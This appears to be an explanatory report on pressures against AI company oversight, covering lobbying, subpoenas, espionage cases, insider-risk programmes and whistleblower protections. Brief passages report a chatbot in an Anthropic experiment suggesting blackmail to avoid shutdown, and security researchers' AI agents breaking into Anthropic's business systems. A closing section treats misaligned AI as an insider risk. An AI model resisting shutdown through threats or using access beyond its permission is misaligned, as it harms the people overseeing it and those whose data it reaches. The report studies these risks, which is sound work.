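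The group's first named target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models, and was running for Congress. Bores said the group wanted to make an example of him. Some of the advertisements attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for US immigration enforcement, rather than over AI. Bores says he left Palantir because of its immigration work.

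Supporters of AI safeguards also spend money on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour such safeguards. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic says all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

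Super PACs have to disclose their donors, so voters can find out who paid for an advertisement. But both camps also use nonprofit groups that don't have to disclose theirs, and the source of that money stays hidden unless the donor comes forward, as Anthropic did. Threatening to spend money against a legislator is lawful, but it can influence people who are never targeted. Another legislator may decide not to sponsor an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores, and nobody would have a record of that decision.

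In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that had supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Calvin said the subpoena covered his private messages about the bill, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

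Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the legal dispute by filing a brief that supported part of Musk's case. He said that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

OpenAI acted under its own name and through a court process, so only the question about threats is in dispute. Asking whether Musk paid for a group's campaign was clearly relevant to the lawsuit. Asking for messages about a state bill was much less relevant, and the requested list of former employees who had talked to a watchdog would have exposed confidential sources. Even if a small organisation hands over nothing, it has to pay a lawyer to respond.

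### Paid influencers and threats of violence

AI safety groups have started paying people with large online audiences. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of the content they produced in that time was about AI's effects on society.

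ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the public knows too little about the risks and gets much of its information from creators. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he wants viewers to hear a variety of opinions. He leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now has his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against the technology.

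CNBC reported in February 2026 that Google and Microsoft were also paying some creators hundreds of thousands of dollars to promote AI products. This is mainly advertising, but people who like a product may be less inclined to support rules that restrict it.

A sponsored video is ordinary advocacy if viewers can see who paid. Fellowships are harder to judge, because someone who sees a single video may not know that its maker had a quota. Accuracy can suffer too. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about one that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Constituents who had seen only the new title would tell their legislator about a more alarming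 result than the main one.

Some people have gone beyond persuasion. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat of violence from a man previously involved with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence and had warned the police and AI companies about him. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed incendiary language from "doomers". A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity.

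Violence and threats of violence are illegitimate even when the person responsible is open and sincere. But writing a book about a danger is not a threat, and millions of people have read or watched similar warnings without attacking anyone. Both incidents involved an AI company and its staff, not the people who oversee them. However, directors, evaluators and regulators also publicly make decisions that anger strangers, and a part-time trustee is much less likely than Altman to have guards at home.

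## Documented spying inside AI companies

An attacker with access to an AI company's offices or systems can learn what its directors and safety staff are discussing without persuading or threatening anyone. The strength of the evidence varies greatly between the known cases. One ended in a jury verdict, another is still only a charge, and the only evidence for some of the break-ins is what the company or the intruders have said.

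### An OpenAI engineer charged over a hidden recorder

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's counter-surveillance team searched an executive conference room in San Francisco and found a recorder plugged into the back of a television. The company then contacted the FBI (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). The recorder was hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

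On 9 October OpenAI fired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025, and the FBI arrested him. He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

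Prosecutors say cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI later installed one, which filmed him entering and looking behind the television on 5 October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that he asked a workplace tool where executives held their meetings, used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder, and left a bag in another room with his identification and a second recorder inside.

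Forlini describes his return to the room as a continued breakdown in security. But OpenAI may have allowed it partly on purpose, because it was working with the FBI on when to dismiss him, and the footage is now some of the prosecution's clearest evidence.

The alleged foreign contacts are harder to interpret. According to prosecutors, Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that he had a one-way ticket for 12 October, and that a Saudi military official allegedly paid for the flight on which his wife and baby left the day after his arrest.

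Alfozan's lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation so that the family could spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he always planned to come back. They say the military official is an in-law. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, and the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, found the offer problematic. It shows that the Saudi government wanted him released, but the government could want that for a citizen who had never spied for it.

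Nobody has charged Alfozan with spying for Saudi Arabia. The complaint contains no such allegation, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), which quotes prosecutors as leaving open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. Prosecutors opposed releasing him, arguing that their investigation was unfinished, but Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

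Prosecutors have since asked to return Alfozan to custody, calling him a flight risk, while his lawyer says he has complied with all the conditions of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). KQED's headline, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, calls him an alleged spy, which goes further than the charge.

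It is still unclear what the recorder captured. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). But the recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days, so if the prosecutors' description is right, most of the files must have come from another device or an earlier installation. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

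By mid-October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak, and OpenAI had no sign that Alfozan had taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors think many of the recordings may contain trade secrets. OpenAI's leaders also used the room to meet government officials, and the Department of Justice lists "government engagements" among the subjects discussed there. A recorder in that room could have picked up a conversation with a regulator, even if whoever planted it only wanted product plans.

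### A Google engineer convicted of economic espionage

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. The maximum prison sentence per count is 15 years for economic espionage and 10 years for theft of trade secrets.

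Ding took more than 2,000 pages about the chips, servers and software that Google uses to train and run AI models. In May 2022 he began uploading the material to a personal account, after changing its format in a way that avoided immediate detection. Over the following year he discussed becoming the technology chief of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors argued that he also meant to help two bodies controlled by the Chinese government to build an AI supercomputer and design chips. His lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them, but the jury disagreed.

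Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, about 19 months after Ding started uploading files. According to the indictment, he told a company investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads a few weeks later, after it learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. Security footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his US office while Ding was in China.

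Ding mostly copied files that his job allowed him to open, so he didn't need to deceive anyone to get them. Later, to keep his job and his access, he had to mislead the investigator responsible for checking on him. The investigator was protecting Google's property, not judging whether a model was safe, but a safety researcher or director who asks an employee about missing test results also depends on the employee's answer until other evidence turns up.

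### Applicants under false identities

Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees.

Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence that anyone has tried it. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because Anthropic presents it as something that has already happened. But it doesn't include the number of applicants, their nationalities, the jobs they applied for or whether any succeeded.

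There is much more evidence about North Korean remote workers in the wider economy. They apply for technology jobs using stolen or borrowed identities, usually those of Americans. A helper in the United States receives the employer's laptop and keeps it connected, so the worker appears to be in the country. An ordinary background check may find nothing wrong, because the name, address and history belong to a real person. Much of the pay goes to the North Korean government.

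Christina Chapman, who kept such laptops at her home in Arizona, pleaded guilty in February 2025 and was sentenced that July to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. The average of about $55,000 per company looks more like wages than payment for stolen secrets.

Some workers have also sought data. In June 2025 American prosecutors alleged that a remote worker in another North Korean scheme had opened export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A year earlier KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to recognise deception, had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews. The new employee's laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 said its security team had contained the machine before the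 worker got into any of its systems.

AI makes it easier both to get a job and to keep it. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to prepare for interviews, write code and communicate with colleagues, and that some seemed unable to do basic technical work without it. In December 2025, Amazon said it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024. That figure doesn't show how many such applicants other employers failed to catch.

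None of these cases involved a job in AI oversight. An AI evaluation organisation that hires remotely could still attract someone who only wants the salary. That person might be able to read unpublished test results, and their government could later ask for them. Someone who took the job in order to spy would do the same work and might be just as hard to recognise.

### Break-ins from outside

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, citing unnamed people who knew about the breach. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged the incident and said the company had dealt with it. Nobody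 has publicly identified the hacker or brought charges.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government. That belief may have been correct, but for more than a year outside overseers had no official account of a breach that might have affected their view of OpenAI's security.

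If engineers argue in a staff forum about whether a safety test is adequate, an intruder can learn technical details and also which engineers have doubts and which ones their colleagues listen to. The New York Times did not report that the hacker was looking for this information about the staff.

In 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their own AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

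Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk from the intrusion and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Cathedral, a security startup, gains publicity from a dramatic account and Anthropic benefits from a reassuring one, so the safest facts are those that neither disputes: agents got in through another company's software and reached some information that Anthropic had not meant to share.

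Salary records and internal messages stolen from an AI lab may be more useful for putting pressure on overseers than model weights or source code, which are the usual measure of how bad a break-in is. Salaries can suggest who might be tempted by money, and messages can reveal a quarrel or a private doubt. An intruder could therefore get material for blackmail, or for a convincing approach under false pretences, from a system that the company does not regard as its most sensitive.

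Constantin also mentions the November 2026 case of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and returned within two weeks. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026), Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

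### What the intruders sought, and what nobody would have noticed

| Case | How well established | What the intruder apparently sought |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Charged; the defendant pleaded not guilty | Conversations in an executive meeting room, for an unknown purpose |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Proved at trial | Designs and software for AI computing systems |
| False applicants to Anthropic | Reported by Anthropic, with no public charges | A job, for an unknown purpose |
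| North Korean remote workers | Admitted in some cases, alleged in others | Mostly wages, sometimes data |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Reported by the press and acknowledged by OpenAI | Unknown, though the hacker took details of AI technology |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Admitted by Cathedral and partly confirmed by Anthropic | Proof that its agents could get in |

No public evidence shows that anyone in the table tried to change a safety decision. The SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI staff were probably meant to steal information. Ding's case, the best established, involved technology unrelated to oversight. If prosecutors are right about the recorder, an ordinary employee could eavesdrop on a company's leaders, which would matter to anyone who oversees the company from those meetings, but it would not show that the employee could have influenced the leaders' decisions.

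Stealing files and steering a decision also require different skills. Ding could copy documents alone and had about 19 months before Google noticed. Someone who wanted a model released early would have to know who decides, give them false information that fits everything else they have seen, and hope that no colleague checks it.

However, companies are better at noticing theft than manipulation. They can record every upload and search a room for microphones, but they can't tell from a log that a safety researcher changed their mind because a colleague lied to them. American prosecutors can also charge someone with stealing trade secrets or secretly recording a meeting, but no equally obvious charge exists for misleading a private company's safety committee. A company that discovered such a lie might dismiss the employee and never explain why.

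Some cases also stay undocumented because companies don't disclose them. OpenAI's executives kept the 2023 breach private partly because no customer data was involved, and the same reasoning would apply to most attempts to manipulate safety staff. A company that disclosed such manipulation would also have to admit that someone had misled the people responsible for its models' safety, which could cast doubt on earlier releases.

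Suppose ten people stole technology from AI labs and ten others tried to manipulate safety staff. If companies noticed half of the thefts and disclosed 60% of those, about three thefts would become public. If they noticed only 10% of the manipulation attempts and disclosed 20% of those, there would be about an 82% chance that none became public. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the lack of a public case of manipulation is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, although it doesn't suggest that anyone has.

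Publicity can also make spying look more common or more political than it is. In announcing Alfozan's arrest, the Director of National Intelligence spoke of "foreign threats" to American intellectual property, although the complaint did not allege that Alfozan worked for a foreign government. OpenAI used the case to advertise its models, which it said had helped identify the employee who planted the device. Security companies also have a commercial interest in finding intruders. These incentives favour stories about foreign spies and stolen technology over cases such as an employee quietly misleading a safety team for personal reasons.

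## Insider-risk programmes at AI companies, and staff who raise concerns

An insider-risk programme uses vetting, access limits, monitoring and support to prevent or detect harm by people with authorised access. At an AI company, it can protect safety researchers from people who want to bribe or deceive them, but it also monitors the researchers. A researcher gathering evidence that a model is dangerous may open unusual files, copy them and contact outsiders, much as Linwei Ding did while taking Google's trade secrets.

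### The parts of a programme

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides security measures into those an employer takes before trusting someone with access and those it takes afterwards. Paul Martin formerly headed the British government body that advises organisations on protective security.

Employers vet applicants by checking their identity, criminal record, education and past jobs, and for sensitive posts may also look for large debts or links to a hostile state. These checks can catch an invented degree, but they do little against a North Korean worker using a real American's identity, and nothing against someone who is honest when hired and changes later. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after joining. But known insiders are mostly people who got caught, and trained agents may be better at avoiding detection, so planted agents could be more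 common than known cases suggest.

Access limits reduce the harm one person can do. A designer working on a chat window does not need to open the results of a biological weapons test. But people often keep their old permissions when they change jobs within a company, a problem called privilege creep. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommends giving administrators extra access only for a specific task and removing it automatically afterwards.

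With two-person approval, nobody can copy model weights or switch off a safeguard alone. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each approver, and those chances are independent, the chance of corrupting both is 1%. Real approvers are less independent. They may be friends, and someone who has approved 200 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

Monitoring software records what staff open, copy and send, learns what is normal for each person, and raises an alert when their activity departs from it. Companies also check their buildings. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports that a routine sweep found a recorder in an OpenAI conference room.

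An investigator then has to find out whether an alert has an innocent explanation. This usually means reading messages and interviewing people, so a mistake at this stage can harm an employee most. The investigator can also be deceived, as when Ding persuaded Google's investigator that he had deleted the files.

Support for staff gets less attention than surveillance but may prevent more harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a common form of blackmail in which the blackmailer persuades someone to do a small favour that seems harmless, then reveals that it was a serious breach and threatens to report them unless they continue. The threat works only if the victim fears the employer's response, so an employer that lets staff admit a small breach without losing their jobs makes this kind of blackmail much harder. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari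 and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs tell regulators whether they have a confidential channel for staff who think someone is targeting them.

When someone leaves, the company closes their accounts, collects their devices, asks them to confirm that they have returned or deleted its data, and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality. It can't take back what they remember, and they may not realise that some of it is secret.

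Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature compared with cyber security, and write that many of its established practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk, but practitioners still have no reliable way to predict who will become an insider. Better evidence is hard to collect because insiders are rare and hide what they do, so an employer that has never caught one can't tell whether its programme works or has missed them.

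Access limits depend less on this evidence than personality tests and behaviour scores do. Removing someone's access to a file makes it harder for them to copy it, whatever their character, while a test or score is useful only if it predicts what people will do. Access limits are therefore probably a better first investment than predictions about people, although Martin and Mercer warn that a determined insider can usually get around them.

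### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do

OpenAI's job advertisements give some idea of what its insider-risk staff are meant to do, though not of how well they do it. The *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, paid $266,000 to $385,000 a year, would write and tune detection rules and supply evidence for investigations with the company's lawyers and personnel department. The advertisement lists threats including abuse of access, theft of intellectual property and new risks within AI infrastructure. The *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator* would protect secret hardware projects, combining records of who entered which building with data about employees' activity and who works with whom.

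The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted sensitive projects to selected staff, who had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers and used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider-risk team. OpenAI confirmed that it had made changes.

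Anthropic tightened the security of its most capable models in May 2025, announcing more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. But in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic said its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues take this to include insiders who work with a state intelligence service. Anthropic also publishes a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risks.

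Meta's programme is known mainly from disputes with former staff. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at its messaging service WhatsApp, sued the company in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that Meta had retaliated against him for raising this and other problems. Meta replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. If Baig is right, Meta lacked a basic part of an insider-risk programme in one of its largest products, although the case is not about AI models.

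### RAND's two frameworks

RAND has published two frameworks that outsiders can use to judge a lab's defences. Both match five levels of security to five kinds of attacker. The earlier one, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing a model's weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 vectors, six of them new, in nine categories.

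| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some personnel measures added for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| 2 | One professional with up to $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Background screening, spot checks, monitoring of behaviour |
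| 4 | A leading state-backed group with up to $10 million | Two-person access, reporting of relationships, travel limits, compulsory holidays |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Compulsory holidays are on this list because somebody else has to do the job while the employee is away, and that person may notice anything irregular.

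Both frameworks include human as well as technical attacks. RAND's 2024 examples of bribery and voluntary cooperation were drawn partly from the cases of Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for money, and Ana Montes, a Pentagon intelligence analyst whom Cuba recruited through her political views. RAND also covered extortion, from simple tricks to threats against a victim's family. It described how a state can train its own agents to be strong applicants for sensitive jobs, which is expensive but highly effective. The agents may have trained long before anyone chose the target organisation.

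An attacker can also gain power over a whole organisation by making a seemingly innocent investment or grant and later using it to demand access. RAND wrote about AI developers, but a nonprofit evaluator with one large donor could be more exposed to this than a lab with billions in revenue.

The 2026 framework adds two vectors that involve people, former employees and elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out secrets in what seems to be an ordinary conversation. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and a spy at a conference dinner has an easy reason to ask about it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human sources as the top threat.

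The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often each one stops an attack. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 framework, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The 2026 framework draws on 20 experts, who largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the damage to productivity and company culture.

### Why a secret that fits in a conversation is harder to guard

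The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a lab lets only one gigabyte a day leave the systems that hold them, copying one terabyte out takes 1,000 days. A lab can also keep the weights on a few servers and let staff use the model without being able to read the weights themselves.

A valuable insight may fit in a few sentences. Staff need it to do their jobs, so it exists in code, notes, slides and people's memories. Limiting data transfer won't stop someone from mentioning it in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said the attention mechanism behind today's language models was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

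Unlike model weights, which are large files, most of what a spy could learn from an overseer can be passed on in a sentence, such as "The committee will ask for a delay." A lab could therefore meet RAND's highest security standard for weights and still fail to protect its safety committee's discussions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups of staff so that nobody knows them all. At Level 5, people with access to the most sensitive group of secrets would have access to no other. This would make work harder for researchers and even harder for overseers, because someone judging whether a model is safe may need its test results, its training methods and the weaknesses in its safeguards. Splitting these among three people would limit what a spy could learn from any one of them, but could also leave nobody with enough information to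 recognise a danger.

The two frameworks are also mainly about preventing theft, so they offer little protection against a colleague who gives a safety committee false results.

### Most alarms point to innocent people

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are malicious. Its monitoring system flags 90% of malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff. It will flag about 4.5 malicious people (5 × 0.9) and about 50 innocent ones (4,995 × 0.01). Only about 8% of the people flagged (4.5 of 54.5) are malicious.

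In general, with *n* staff, *m* of them malicious, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*:

guilty share of those flagged = *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(*n* − *m*))

| Assumptions | Malicious staff flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Guilty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| False positives fall to 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| Only one employee is malicious | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

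Even perfect detection would hardly change the result, because there are so few malicious people to find. Reducing false alarms would change it much more. The assumed rates are probably optimistic, because nobody has reliable warning signs of a malicious insider.

An alert is still informative, because it raises the chance that an employee is malicious about eighty-fold from a baseline of 0.1%. That can justify a discreet second look at the employee's file transfers, but it doesn't justify a dismissal when 11 out of 12 people flagged are innocent.

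If the system assesses everyone monthly and its mistakes are independent, about 11% of innocent staff, or nearly 570 people, will trigger at least one alarm in a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who work at night or across many projects. Safety researchers and internal auditors often work across many projects.

### How monitoring can expose or deter a dissenter

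Suppose that 20 of the 5,000 employees are preparing to report a danger, and that the system flags 30% of them because they read documents outside their usual work and save copies. That adds six people to the list of suspects, more than the 4.5 who are malicious. These figures are invented, but staff who report dangers and malicious insiders do behave in some of the same ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend alerts at Level 3 for sudden increases in the amount of data someone opens. At Level 4, they add surveillance of unusual meetings and of the content of messages.

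They also recommend "canary traps", which are slightly different copies of a secret document. If one appears outside the company, the differences show whose copy it was. A trap can identify a researcher who gave the document to a journalist just as easily as a thief.

Monitoring can deter staff from raising concerns even if the company never misuses it. A researcher who knows that software monitors the company's messages may decide not to ask a colleague whether a test result looks wrong. Overseers would then miss the warning even though nobody decided to suppress it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at Level 2, but define it as a way to report security concerns, such as abuses by insiders. A worry that a model is unsafe to release is a different kind of concern, and the report offers no way to shield such complaints from the surveillance it recommends at higher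 levels.

Confidentiality agreements can silence people even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, believing he was giving up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former staff from the promise unless it was mutual.

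That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit process. The same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its past severance agreements had contained such bans, and promised not to enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

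Dismissals for leaking are harder to judge from outside, because the company has most of the evidence. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He says he had written a memo criticising the company's defences against foreign spies and shared it with board members. According to him, OpenAI dismissed him for showing a planning document on safety to three outside researchers, and told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. OpenAI said that his concerns did not lead to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

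By Aschenbrenner's own account, he had shared an internal document with outsiders. The dispute is about why OpenAI punished him so severely. Monitoring can make such disputes more common, because almost anyone whose records an employer has kept for years will have broken some rule. A company can search those records for a reason to remove a critic, and it will appear to have done so even when the breach it found is serious.

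Meta dismissed about 20 employees in February 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company, and said it expected to dismiss more. A spokesperson said Meta tells staff that leaking is against its policies "no matter the intent". Companies have good reasons to keep product plans secret, and nothing suggests that these employees were reporting dangers. But unless the law makes an exception, a rule that ignores intent treats someone who reveals a suppressed safety test the same as someone who reveals a launch date.

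### Legal protection, and channels outside the monitors' reach

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

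The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence of such a risk might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. The act doesn't cover outside evaluators, because they are not the developer's employees. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so it would not have covered Aschenbrenner's document even if it had been in force.

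The European Union protects whistleblowers more broadly. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and employers can't use a contract to remove these rights. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. It may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no EU law.

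These laws mostly help after a company has found out who made a report. A reporting channel that the security team can't see protects staff earlier. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, to update them monthly on the investigation, and to inform officers and directors of the reports at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must leave that person out of the quarterly updates. OpenAI promised an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has run an encrypted reporting tool since November 2025.

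Staff who use an anonymous hotline from a company laptop may still be identifiable. If monitoring software records the screen or the sites someone visits, the security team can see who opened the hotline's page when a report arrived. It would be safer if an outside organisation ran the hotline and staff were told to use it from their own devices. The company could also exclude messages to regulators and lawyers from content monitoring, and require someone outside the security team to approve any search of a person's messages. Giving a board committee access to a log of those searches would help show whether investigators were looking for whistleblowers.

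A thief could try to claim these protections. That risk is manageable if the protection depends on where the information goes. Sending a test result to the attorney general is very different from uploading chip designs to a personal account, as Ding did. It is harder to judge a researcher who copies far more than a report needs. An independent reviewer would have to decide whether the researcher had a legitimate reason to copy the extra files.

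### Treating AI systems as insiders

AI agents now have access that companies once gave only to staff. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should treat models in sensitive jobs as insiders. The memo comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. American officials already include unwitting harm in their definition of insider risk, so they can apply the idea to a model without settling whether it has intentions. But most of the rules refer to "a person" or to personnel, so existing programmes may not cover AI.

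| Part of the programme | For an employee | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Criminal record, past jobs, debts | Tests in the setting where it will work, and its record of misbehaviour |
| Access | Permissions for a job | Permissions for a task, which end with the task |
| Monitoring | Files, messages and building entry | Commands, and its reasoning where people can read it |
| Support | Help with debts or threats | No clear equivalent |
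| Departure | Closed accounts and returned devices | Withdrawn access and a check for remaining copies |

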